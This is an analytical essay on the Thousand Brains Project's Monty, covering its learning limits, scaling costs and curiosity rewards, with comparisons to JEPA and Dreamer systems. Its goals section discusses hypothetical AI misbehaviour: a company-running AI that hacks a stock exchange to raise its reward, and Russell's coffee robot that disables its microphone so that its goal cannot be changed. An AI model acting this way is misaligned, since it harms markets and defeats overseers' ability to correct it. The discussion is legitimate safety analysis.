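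These gaps depend on one another. A system can't learn that a lamp has a switch until it can treat the lamp and the switch as separate things, and it can't learn to turn on the lamp until it knows what the switch does.

### Learning without labels

The Thousand Brains Project has run a small experiment in which Monty received no labels. The finger-like agent explored ten objects, one at a time, in ten fixed orientations. On the first pass, Monty should have recognised none of the objects and created a new model for each. On later passes, it should have recognised each object and added to that object's model.

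| Objects | Correctly treated as new, first pass | Correct on later passes | Objects per model | Models per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten distinct | 70% | 83% | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Ten distinct, with sensor noise | 70% | 68% | 1.19 | 2.11 |
| Ten similar | 40% | 87% | 2.60 | 1.30 |

The similar objects got the best score on later passes only because of how the developers count correct answers. If Monty mistakes a can of peaches for a can of tomatoes, it adds the peach can's points to the tomato model, and the developers then accept that model as the right answer for both cans. The averages in the last row imply that Monty had only five models for ten objects, while a perfect learner would have exactly one for each. The developers point out that a system that merged all the objects into one model would score 100% on later passes.

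One mistake makes the next more likely. Suppose the tomato can is red, the peach can is yellow, and the module mistakes the peach can for the tomato can. It treats the different colour as new information, so it stores yellow points among the red ones. The merged model can now gain evidence from both red and yellow cans, so the next yellow can is more likely to be merged into it too.

Monty can also end up with two models of the same object. If it sees a mug from an angle that its half-finished model doesn't cover, it might fail to recognise the mug and start a second model. Later views are then added to one model or the other, so both stay incomplete for longer. Once both are complete, they match the mug about equally well, and neither gets far enough ahead for Monty to stop. Sensor noise made such splits more likely, and each object ended up in about two models.

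The objects in this experiment appeared alone. On a breakfast table, Monty would also have to detect when its sensor had moved off the mug and onto a cereal box. Its only evidence would be an unexpected reading, which could have three explanations. If the sensor is on a different object, Monty should switch to another model. If the object is a new one that resembles the mug, Monty should start a new model. If the object is the familiar mug but the model lacks this part, Monty should add a point to the existing model.

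The team discussed one possible signal, prediction error, in a meeting recorded as the Thousand Brains Project's *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025). A merged model of the two cans would often predict red where the sensor found yellow. If the error persisted, the module could split the model in two. The published learning rule does not include this step.

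How finely a system should categorise objects also depends on the purpose. A cook needs to tell canned peaches from canned tomatoes, but someone stacking shelves may only need to know that both are cans. The developers want test data labelled at several levels of detail, so they can tell a useful category from a mistake. For separate, rigid objects, all this looks like an engineering problem, since statisticians have long had methods for grouping unlabelled observations and revising the groups.

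### The cost of a growing memory

A system that finds its own objects will soon know many. Monty's workload at each step grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, so the table below extrapolates the published figures linearly. The times are scaled from the 225 seconds per trial that the finger-like agent took with 77 objects, sensor noise and new orientations. The last column uses the team's guess that one module should hold at most 100 objects.

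| Known objects | Hypotheses to update | Time per trial | Numbers stored | Modules needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1× | 225 seconds | 4 million | 1 |
| 10,000 | 130× | 8 hours | 520 million | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,000× | 34 days | 52 billion | 10,000 |

The times in the table are very rough. Part of the 225 seconds is spent running the simulator, which wouldn't take longer with more objects. But Monty needs more steps when it has more candidates to tell apart. Going from 10 distinct objects to all 77 raised the time per trial from 33 seconds to 225, mostly because the number of steps rose from 29 to 103, while the time per step only doubled. Even if the times in the table are several times too high, a robot would still need hours to recognise a mug, which is too slow for practical use.

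Spreading the objects over many modules lets the work run in parallel but increases the total, because the system needs duplicate models. Modules can vote on a mug only if several of them have learned mugs. If every module could vote with every other, as in the published tests, 10,000 modules would form about 50 million pairs.

Monty could use an index, as search engines do, to look up only the stored points that resemble the curvature and colour of its first reading. But if someone had painted a white mug red, an index based on colour would discard the right model before scoring began. A wide view of the scene could also narrow the candidates, but Monty's learning modules never receive it.

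Linear growth therefore seriously limits the current program, but researchers in other fields have dealt with similar problems, and solving this one probably doesn't require a new theory of intelligence. The team prefers to solve it by having models share parts, which depends on overcoming the next obstacle.

### Objects made of other objects

A hundred mug shapes and a hundred logos make 10,000 possible mugs. A system would need 10,000 full models to store every mug whole, but only 200 if it stored shapes and logos separately, plus a short record of which logo goes where on each mug it has encountered.

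Monty's shared message format makes this possible in principle, because a higher module can store "this logo, at this angle" at a point on a mug, just as it would store a patch of red.

Viviane Clay, the project's executive director, described this work in a forum reply in *The road to a Generally-Intelligent Monty?*, apparently from early 2026. She wrote that the team had a solid theory, had built prototypes the previous year and was now integrating them. Monty already had a basic ability to learn objects made of parts, and the team had set aside the first half of the year to make that ability more robust. In April the Thousand Brains Project was still reporting debugging and improvements.

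The first test set consists of common objects, such as mugs and bowls, with logos on them. A harder set that tests whole scenes is still to come, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects*. The team has also tried Monty on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset* says Monty's ability to generalise there "is not great", because two people's versions of the same letter can differ a lot in overall shape. The developers expect Monty to do better when a lower module learns the strokes and a higher one learns how they fit together. That is plausible, since the strokes of a letter vary less than their exact arrangement, but the higher module will still have to recognise letters whose strokes are slightly out of place.

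Stacking modules also makes the labelling problem worse. Suppose the lower module has merged the fork and the spoon, and a higher module has learned a table setting that contains the merged object. If the lower module later corrects its mistake, the higher one still refers to an object that no longer exists. The Thousand Brains Project raises a related concern in its FAQ, saying it may deliberately slow learning in the lower modules so that their models don't change too quickly for the higher ones. That would give up some of Monty's speed, one of its main advantages.

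It is also unclear how to score such a system. The Thousand Brains Project's *Figure out Performance Measures and Supervision in Heterarchy* explains that a higher module learning a dinner table without labels would probably also form its own coarse model of a knife. There would then be models of the knife at two levels, and neither would be wrong. The developers suggest teaching Monty the fork and knife alone before showing it the table. This would make the early experiments easier to interpret, but people would again be choosing what the system learns and when.

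In January 2026 the Thousand Brains Project was still debating whether to publish a paper on this work or spend the time on Monty itself (outline of *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*, 2026). Composition has working prototypes and a fairly detailed theory, but no one has tested whether it works through five or six levels, with errors at each.

### Things that move and change

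Monty can predict what its sensor will find after a movement, but not what will happen while it stays still. The Thousand Brains Project's *Other Aspects* confirms that Monty currently makes no predictions about change over time. So it can learn the shape of a closed stapler, but has no way to represent that staplers open.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* proposes giving each learning module a second reference frame. The first would still store features at locations, while the second would store changes at locations and their timing, such as an edge that starts to rise at a certain point. The module would recognise a behaviour by testing hypotheses, as it does for shapes.

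The two frames would share movement information but otherwise be independent. A module could therefore learn how a hinge moves by watching a stapler and later recognise the same motion in a lid it had never seen. That kind of generalisation would be useful, and the design would reuse most of the existing code.

Some of the new parts will be difficult. When a sensor moves, everything appears to shift, so the sensor module would have to separate the object's motion from the sensor's. A sensor that sees only a small patch can also miss most of a fast movement. To handle this, the developers expect to rely more on voting, with a shared timing signal to keep the modules synchronised. Once the stapler has opened, its upper arm is no longer at the position stored in the shape model, so the behaviour model has to correct the shape model. The team says it has a potential solution to this last problem.

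The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behavior Test Bed* plans five levels of difficulty:

1. Objects that repeat the same movement.
2. One behaviour on different objects or at different angles, and movements that pause.
3. An object with several behaviours in different places.
4. One behaviour at different speeds.
5. Changes in a feature, such as colour, with no movement.

At every step during learning, the experimenters would give Monty the object's identity, its pose and the stage of the movement. The test environment is still an early version. It can simulate joints and springs, and its example is a simplified stapler.

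Clay wrote that the team would prototype these ideas during 2026. In an undated forum reply in *Extending and Generalizing TBT Learning Models*, the team estimated that support for objects that change over time was at least 6 to 12 months away.

The developers claim that the method applies to "every type of behavior we observe in the world". It suits a stapler or a traffic light, which go through a fixed set of changes. It is much less clear how it would handle a dog, whose next move depends on what it has noticed and what it wants. A stored sequence of changes could capture how a dog runs, but it wouldn't predict where it will go. A towel is also a problem because it can fold in endless ways, and Clay lists deformation as a separate capability that the team still has to add. Modelling hinged objects looks like an engineering problem with a reasonable plan, but modelling animals and people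 will probably take more than this plan offers.

### Actions that change the world

So far, Monty's movements change only what it senses. A learning module can set a goal of moving the sensor to a mug's handle, but not a goal of filling the mug.

The Thousand Brains Project says in its FAQ that each module would eventually propose a desired state for the things it has learned about, and that other modules would break this down into simpler goals. For example, a module that has learned a coffee machine's structure might set an open lid as the goal, and a module that has learned about the lid would compute how to lift it. The developers expect this arrangement to handle tasks of any complexity, because no single module would need to represent the whole task.

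That describes how to use causal knowledge once Monty has it. Monty would first have to learn that lifting the lid opens it, and that the switch does nothing useful until there is water in the tank. Clay called learning causal models and producing actions to achieve goals "the biggest open question in our theory at the moment", and said it would be the team's main brainstorming topic for the following year.

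In the FAQ, the developers describe a person who, while humming, flips a switch that opens a door and then climbs onto a platform. The person doesn't conclude that humming helped, because their causal knowledge of the world makes this unlikely. This doesn't explain how a system with no causal knowledge would start learning what causes what. Such a system could experiment by flipping the switch in silence, but it can't test everything it happened to be doing. Planning also takes a lot of computation when the useful result comes late. With ten possible actions, there are a million different sequences of six.

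Other researchers have worked on this problem for decades through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to rewards. Some versions learn a model of the world and plan with it. Leadholm and colleagues say that Monty could use reinforcement learning too, but they leave this to future research. Monty's developers might therefore be able to use existing methods to solve part of the problem. But they don't have a rule for learning cause and effect that is as quick and local as the one Monty uses for shapes. If they have to rely on slow trial and error, Monty would lose much of its claimed advantage over deep learning on the tasks where that advantage matters most.

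### Leaving the simulator

Monty's method depends on knowing how its sensor has moved. DanML asked on the forum whether the project assumed that the hardware would provide this information. The Thousand Brains Project's *Application Criteria* states that Monty must receive it to learn structured models.

The developers could not track the tablet's movement through space, so Monty learned from scans in the simulator before it was tested on real photographs. That experiment therefore didn't test sensorimotor learning in the real world.

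The Thousand Brains Project has been removing some of the practical obstacles. In the first quarter of 2026, it made major progress on separating the motor system from the code that connects Monty to a particular environment, which should make it easier to swap a simulator for a robot. Its prototype with the MuJoCo physics simulator should also help with the move to robots, because a robot needs practice with objects that fall over when it pushes them.

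The team also completed a research prototype of a sensor module that follows flat patterns along an object's surface. With such a module, the system could learn a logo or a printed letter, which has almost no shape for a depth camera to measure. Clay says that the learning module needed no changes. If published tests confirm this, they would be modest evidence that one learning module can learn many kinds of thing.

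The project finished preparing its ultrasound code for release in the same quarter. Ultrasound is a sensible choice because the operator already moves a small sensor over a surface, and each image can be interpreted only by knowing where the probe was. Reliable tracking, noisy depth readings and collisions are hard problems, but roboticists have long worked on all of them, and solving them doesn't depend on the Thousand Brains Theory being right.

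### Abstract knowledge

The developers claim that the neocortex also uses reference frames for language, societies and mathematics. If so, thinking about a subject would be like moving through a space, and a module that can learn to recognise a mug could learn algebra given suitable input.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2016 brain-scanning experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, which the FAQ cites. People learned about birds whose necks and legs varied in length, so each bird could be plotted as a point on a graph of neck length against leg length. When they imagined a bird changing shape, their brain activity showed a pattern like the one grid cells produce when an animal crosses a room. People can evidently use map-like codes for more than physical space. But the experimenters chose a problem with two continuous, measurable dimensions, which is about as close to a physical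 map as a concept can get.

Part of the signal also came from the entorhinal cortex, which is already known to have grid cells. The Thousand Brains Project replies that finding such maps there doesn't rule them out in cortical columns, where slower learning would make them harder to detect. That is fair, but it only explains why evidence of maps in the columns is missing and doesn't show that they exist.

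A family tree shows what makes abstract knowledge difficult. The developers use this example themselves: someone meets a new family and fits its members into the general pattern of parents, children and cousins. They write that they are still working out how Monty would do this. Its models can have up to three dimensions, which is enough to draw a family tree, but Monty moves through them by adding displacements, and the order of addition makes no difference:

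$$x + a + b = x + b + a$$

A person's mother's brother is their uncle, but their brother's mother is normally their own mother. Simple displacements can't represent both the "mother" and "brother" relations, because displacements lead to the same place in either order. Monty could store each link separately as a labelled connection, but it would then lose the main benefit of a reference frame, which is being able to work out where a route leads without having taken it before.

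In 2020 Whittington and colleagues described a neural network, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, that represents such relations differently. It learned a separate transformation for each kind of relation and could infer missing links in family trees. But it learned those transformations by back-propagation, which Monty doesn't use. Nobody has shown how a learning module could discover the right space, and the right movements through it, using Monty's distinctive kind of learning.

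A convincing demonstration would start with a learning module that had already learned household objects. Researchers would let it explore several families by asking who is related to whom, without telling it how to lay them out. They would then give it a few of the relations in a new family and ask for the rest. Without a special component for families, the module would have to do better than a program that only memorises links. If the researchers supplied the coordinates, as they now supply an object's orientation to Monty, they would have solved the hardest part of the problem themselves.

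The developers suggest that Monty might one day navigate the internet as a non-physical space. Web pages have no natural distances or directions between them, however, so the same difficulty would arise, even though following a link is an action with a predictable result. Of the obstacles to learning in general, this one most clearly needs a new idea.

### The project's replies to its critics

In the thread where Clay set out the roadmap, a forum member called AgentRev argued that general intelligence would need many more components, including modules for attention, social cues, planning and associative memory. Clay replied that the team doesn't plan to add fundamentally new components. Every part of the neocortex would correspond to the same learning module with different inputs, and the remaining capabilities would come from "tweaks" to that module or to the routing of information. Even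 the hippocampus, which quickly forms memories of new places and events, might need only a module that learns and forgets unusually fast.

"Tweaks" seems a fair word for a module that stores changes as well as features, but less so for causal learning, because the team says it has no theory of that yet and so can't know how large a change it will require. The behaviour work will be an early test. It would strengthen Clay's position if Monty learns hinges and switches with little more than a new sensor module and a clock signal, and AgentRev's if each level of the test bed needs its own special mechanism.

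Critics also ask why the project avoids deep learning when it works so well. The developers say in the FAQ that they have made most of their conceptual progress by setting it aside and working from neuroscience and the problems brains have to solve. They might eventually use it for low-level processing or practised motor skills, but only if it proves essential. They also accept that deep learning is better for some tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure from a fixed set of examples. This division of labour is reasonable for a small research team, although it means doing without components that could help with noisy depth images today.

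The developers' reply about the limits of deep learning has held up less well. In the FAQ, they argue that deep-learning systems generalise poorly beyond their training data. One sign they give is the systems' difficulty with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. They describe the first reasoning models as searching over learned responses without truly thinking with a model of the world. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7% on the original version, and 87.5% with much more computing power. The developers can therefore no longer use those puzzles as evidence that deep learning has reached its limit, although a high score doesn't show that the model reasons as people do, or that it could learn from a few minutes of handling an unfamiliar object.

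## Where goals, rewards and curiosity would come from

Even if Monty's developers overcame all these obstacles, the system would still need a reason to study one thing instead of another. Byrnes gives the example of an intelligence wandering through a forest. It could build better models of insects, dirt or clouds, or it could ignore the forest and try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

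A world model can't determine what is worth learning, because it predicts what will happen without ranking which predictions matter. Making accurate prediction the goal doesn't help either, since the system could achieve it by watching a blank wall. Designers have to add something that makes some learning more valuable than the rest.

### The neocortex as a map

Hawkins agrees that motivation has to be added. In *A Thousand Brains*, he compares the neocortex to a map, which people can use for good or ill but which "has no motivations on its own". In people, he says, motives come from older parts of the brain. In his example, those parts signal hunger and the neocortex identifies two places to find food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The older parts associate tigers with danger and reject the second route. A machine would have no such motives unless its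 designers deliberately included them. Hawkins expects that they will, because nobody wants to send construction robots to Mars and find them idle.

Clay takes the same view of Monty. In *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, markellingsen raised the brain's role in ethics and spirituality. Clay replied that the question sounded like "asking whether a map has ethics". She wrote that Monty only learns models and that the human user decides what to do with them.

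That is a fair description of Monty today. Its modules set goals for its sensors, but only to recognise whatever the experimenters have put in front of it. The comparison fits less well with the ambition to build a machine that learns as children do, because children largely decide for themselves what to explore. Monty can't pass the fourth test of autonomous learning if it remains a map and people decide how to extend it.

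### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes accepts that goals are separate from intelligence, but thinks that adding the right goals is much harder than Hawkins suggests. His argument builds on the tiger story:

1. *Something has to judge plans.* The learner proposes a plan, and another part of the machine, which Byrnes calls the judge, approves or rejects it.
2. *The judge has to be fairly simple.* A judge that understood the world as well as the learner would be a second intelligent machine, and it would need motives of its own.
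3. *A simple judge can't understand the plans.* Suppose the Mars robot needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that nobody packed. The judge has to encourage good ideas for finding lubricant without knowing what lubricant is.
4. *The judge therefore has to learn which thoughts lead to reward.* When the learner imagines an oxygen machine leading to a colony, the judge records that the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" is probably good.

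Reinforcement learning has a standard method for the last step, called temporal-difference learning. In a simple version, each thought $s$ has a stored value $V(s)$, which moves part of the way towards the value of the thought it leads to, $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

Suppose a colony is worth 10, everything else starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. When the robot first imagines the oxygen machine leading to the colony, the machine's value rises to 5. If it then imagines the gear leading to the machine, the gear's value rises to 2.5. If it next imagines the lubricant leading to the gear, the lubricant's value rises to 1.25. With repetition, all three values approach 10.

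This arrangement can produce unintended goals in two ways. First, the designers may give the judge the wrong rule, which researchers call outer misalignment. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and whose judge rewards only a higher share price. The machine could fully satisfy that rule by hacking the stock exchange.

The stored values can also drift away from what the rule would reward, which is called inner misalignment. For example, if all the robot's successful plans involved getting money, money would acquire a high value, and the robot might keep collecting it even after the money stopped helping the colony. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, who has a section in his book on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and clearly approves of it doing so.

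In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes sets this argument within his wider theory of the brain, in which innate drives act as the reward function, so pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. He calls the hard-wired part that supplies these drives the "steering subsystem". He considers the safe use of such a design an unsolved technical problem.

The second step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. One reader objected that the judge could be a complicated neural network that had learned to recognise good and bad plans and needed no motives of its own. AI companies already do something similar when they train a network to predict which replies people will prefer and use it to score a chatbot's answers. Byrnes asked in reply what examples the designers would train the judge on. A learned judge could take much more into account than a short program,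 but it would have to assess plans unlike any of its examples. His argument shows how unintended goals could arise, but not how likely they are.

Designers could also leave out the judge and build a system that only predicts. Byrnes once liked this idea, but he now doubts that such a system would be very capable. Solving a hard problem means deciding which thoughts to pursue and when to give up, and he thinks people learn to do this through reward. If he is right, a brain-like machine needs rewards to think well, even if people choose everything it studies.

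### Hawkins on keeping control

Hawkins expects people to stay in control of intelligent machines. He says designers will build in safeguards, and compares these to a car that brakes for an obstacle whatever the driver does. He also argues that a machine with a harmful goal would be a serious threat only if it accepted its first request and ignored later ones, and also commanded enough resources to prevent people from stopping it. He considers both conditions improbable. He notes that society already avoids concentrating power this way, for example by requiring several people to launch a nuclear missile.

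The comparison with a car leaves out an important difference, which is that a car doesn't look for ways around its brakes. Engineers could block the commands that copy a machine's program, but a machine that was motivated to copy itself and understood the block might find another way to do it. The block would then work reliably only if the machine were also motivated to leave it in place.

Byrnes challenges the first of the two improbabilities with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. Hearing the request would change the robot's goal, and it would no longer fetch the coffee. The robot judges its options by its current goal, so it prefers to switch off its microphone and fetch the coffee, although nobody programmed it to ignore requests.

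Hawkins said in a Numenta research meeting that he found this hard to believe, because he would stop if someone asked him to. But people have many competing goals and care what others think of them. By Hawkins's own argument about maps, a machine would have such motives only if its designers added them.

Russell's robot needs foresight and some understanding of how people could change its goals, and Monty has neither. Byrnes also accepts that some goals, such as doing whatever a human overseer wants, might lead a machine to let people switch it off. Hawkins's confidence is therefore reasonable for current systems but harder to justify for a general learning system with goals of its own, especially if such systems arrive as suddenly as Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 1*.

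### Curiosity as an algorithm

Researchers have been trying to turn curiosity into a reward since at least 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber published early work on the idea. The usual approach adds an internal reward to whatever the system earns from its task:

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r^{\text{curiosity}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, explains that early versions rewarded prediction error. The system predicted what it would sense next and received more reward the further off it was. This drew it towards things it didn't yet understand.

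Rewarding prediction error fails when something can never be predicted. A screen of random static produces a large error however long the system watches, so the system never loses interest in it. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. The remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error.

The table below illustrates the difference with invented numbers. A robot can examine a familiar spoon, a new toy or a television showing static, and the table lists its prediction error on each visit.

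| Visit | Spoon: error | Toy: error | Television: error | Toy: progress | Television: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for error would try everything once and then go back to the toy. After that second visit, the toy's error would be 6 and the television's would still be 8, so the robot would watch static from then on, even though it only half understood the toy. A robot rewarded for progress would keep playing with the toy until it had nothing more to learn from it, then look for something else.

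Real static is less tidy. Its errors might be 7, 9 and 8, and subtracting each from the one before would give rewards of −2 and +1 when the robot had learned nothing. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by training a second network to predict the average error that the previous version of the model would have made in the same situation. The reward is this expected error minus the actual one:

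$$r^{\text{curiosity}}_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

Here $o_t$ is what the system senses, $a_t$ is its action, $g$ is the second network's prediction and $\varepsilon_t$ is the current model's error. With an expected error of 8, the rewards for the static would be +1, −1 and 0, which add up to zero. The researchers measure errors on a logarithmic scale, so halving a small error earns the same reward as halving a large one.

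Progress has drawbacks as a reward. The system has to spend some time on everything before it can tell where it is improving. It will also ignore anything too far beyond its current ability to learn from, so it has to try such things again later. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes learning progress as an abstract target, for which prediction error and its change over time are only proxies.

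### Does rewarding progress work?

Hou and colleagues tested their learning-progress method in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no reward except curiosity. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the system's view with a random photograph. Their method explored the most in both of these noisy mazes. In the maze without noise, a rival method that rewards unfamiliar places did slightly better.

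They found a similar pattern in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and fed the system random numbers. The table compares three of the methods by how much of the range of positions and speeds they explored.

| What the method rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
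| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the system can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding prediction error worked very well without noise but almost completely failed with it. Noise reduced the performance of the learning-progress method much less, but that method's lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain, because each result averages only five runs and the learning-progress runs varied by about 15 percentage points. The clearest benefit of rewarding learning progress is protection against noise, though it reduced exploration somewhat in the version without noise.

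Rewarding learning progress doesn't always help. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them as it acts. A reward based on prediction error gave the best results, and one based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The best reward seems to depend on how noisy the environment is and how well the system can measure its own improvement.

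The noise in Hou and colleagues' tests was also easy to separate from everything else. But water from a kitchen tap is partly predictable, so a robot could keep slightly improving its model of the splashes long after the improvements had stopped being useful.

### What the fourth test requires

Amayuelas and colleagues set out five requirements for a curious AI system:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
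2. It improves those predictions as it interacts with the environment.
3. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

The fifth is essentially the same as the fourth test of autonomous learning. The researchers say no system yet meets all five. Of the systems they discuss, AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the fifth. It chooses its own research questions, but only about datasets that people supply.

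They also suggest a check for the third requirement. Given several actions about equally useful for its task, a curious system should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers switch off the curiosity reward. A similar check would work for the fourth test if a robot could choose among objects instead of actions.

Learning progress isn't enough to pass that test well. A robot might improve equally fast at predicting insects and human speech, and progress alone would give it no reason to favour speech. Byrnes thinks a young brain-like AI would need a built-in signal that speech sounds matter more than other sounds, much like the bias newborns have. A curious robot might also take a coffee machine apart because it would learn a lot from it. Designers would have to give the robot some sense of what is worth learning and what to leave alone, so they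 would again face Byrnes's problem of building a good judge.

They would also have to choose $\beta$. If laying the table earns 3 points and the new toy offers 4 points of progress, the robot lays the table when $\beta$ is 0.5 and plays with the toy when $\beta$ is 1.

Monty hasn't been tried on the fourth test. *The Thousand Brains Project* describes how modules would divide up a complex task, with the highest goal coming from an "innate requirement", which the designers would have to supply.

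Members of the two projects' forums have suggested ways future systems could fill the gap. A post in *How to incorporate goals in HTM*, about an earlier brain-inspired system from Numenta, proposes treating the known as boring, the unknown as scary and anything in between as rewarding. *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion* proposes that Monty use prediction errors to guide its exploration.

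If prediction errors directly drove Monty's curiosity, it would have its own version of the noisy-television problem. Its predictions would stay worst wherever its depth camera was least reliable, so it would keep going back there. Counting the new points added to a model would have the same flaw, because noisy readings rarely match stored ones and would keep adding points. A better measure would be how much more accurately Monty predicts what it senses when it returns to an object it has already studied.

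## Other AI systems that learn from experience

The curious systems that Hou and colleagues tested were ordinary neural networks, with no cortical columns. If deep learning can also provide the other parts of autonomous learning, a general learning system doesn't have to be modeled on the cortical column, and the narrow version of the necessity claim is false.

### Predicting video in an abstract space

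Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network learns about the world by predicting a summary of the missing part of its input, such as the next video frame. The summary is a list of numbers that the network learns to compute. Predicting every pixel of the frame instead would waste computation on details nobody can predict, such as the position of each blade of grass.

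Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a system that Meta built on this principle. Its first stage of training goes as follows:

1. The software cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, guesses the lists for the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the full clip and computes the target lists.
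5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and predictor to bring the guesses closer to the targets.

In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

$$L = \lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with blocks hidden, $y$ is the full clip, $\Delta$ marks where the hidden blocks were, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is the copy. The encoder could cheat by producing the same numbers for every clip, which would make the loss zero and the numbers useless. To prevent this, gradient descent never adjusts the copy directly. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's.

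The training set held more than a million hours of unlabeled internet video. People still influenced its contents, because for the largest source, the researchers used software to pick out scenes that resembled those in several standard collections.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. The predictor learned to predict the numbers for the following frame from the current frame and the arm's next movement. This is sensorimotor learning, since the system learns how its view changes when the arm moves, but people chose all the movements.

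A user gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The system tries out 800 possible movements in its world model, refines them over ten rounds, makes the movement whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph, then looks again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan. The researchers tested the system and Octo, a robot model that learns by copying demonstrations, in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Each figure below is an average over 20 trials.

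| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, people also supplied photographs of two intermediate steps. They tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the system had to infer from the picture alone which way the arm would move. Monty avoids that problem by receiving the sensor's location directly.

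V-JEPA 2 passes only the first test of autonomous learning. It stops learning once engineers freeze its weights, and it never acts to gather information, only to reach a goal.

### Larger models and longer plans

LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes the company as building systems that learn the rules of the physical world from sensory data. Its latest published work on planning, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), stacks several world models. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the level below, using its own lists of numbers. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first state on that route becomes the target for the level below.

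In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials when its system had one level and 73% when it had three. Training led the higher levels to keep information about the robot's position and discard information about its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far ahead. A rival design that planned at several timescales but used the same representation at every level had a little over half the success rate of the three-level system, so learning a separate summary at each level helped considerably.

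The method had trouble with videos of real robots in many different rooms. A room is easier to predict than an arm, so training the system to predict accurately led it to learn the room and ignore the arm. Zhang and colleagues had to notice the problem and correct it by adding a second objective, which was to work out from two successive summaries how the arm had moved. They tested the corrected system only by comparing its plans with the paths that human operators had taken, and they haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot.

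Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, studied the effect of scale. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts this paper as AMI's work, but the paper itself says the work was done at Meta. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error $L$ fell smoothly with the computation $C$ used in training:

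$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

Here $E$ is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and the researchers fitted $E$, $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to their results. New abilities appeared in a regular order in simulation. The robot could reach a position after about $10^{20}$ FLOP of training, move while holding an object after about $3 \times 10^{20}$, and get round an obstacle after about $10^{21}$. No model trained with less than about $10^{22}$ FLOP could push an object towards a target.

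Given only one photograph of the desired result, the largest model controlled a real robot arm and grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. Zholus and colleagues had already gone through the same recordings several times and had little more to gain from them. They expect further progress to depend more on new and more varied interaction data than on larger models. A robot that could choose its own experiments could provide such data, so deep learning researchers also have reason to want the third and fourth tests solved.

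### Practising in imagination

V-JEPA 2 searches for a plan each time it moves. An agent can instead learn habits by practising inside its world model, as in Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning systems. A typical Dreamer agent acts in its environment, stores what happened, trains a world model on the stored experience, and then improves its behaviour by trial and error in imagined episodes. Zholus and colleagues note that one version mastered Atari video games and that another group used the method to teach physical robots to walk and handle objects.

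Such an agent gathers its own data and trains on old experience alongside new, which limits forgetting. It partly passes the second and third tests, but it fails the fourth because its designers still decide what counts as a reward.

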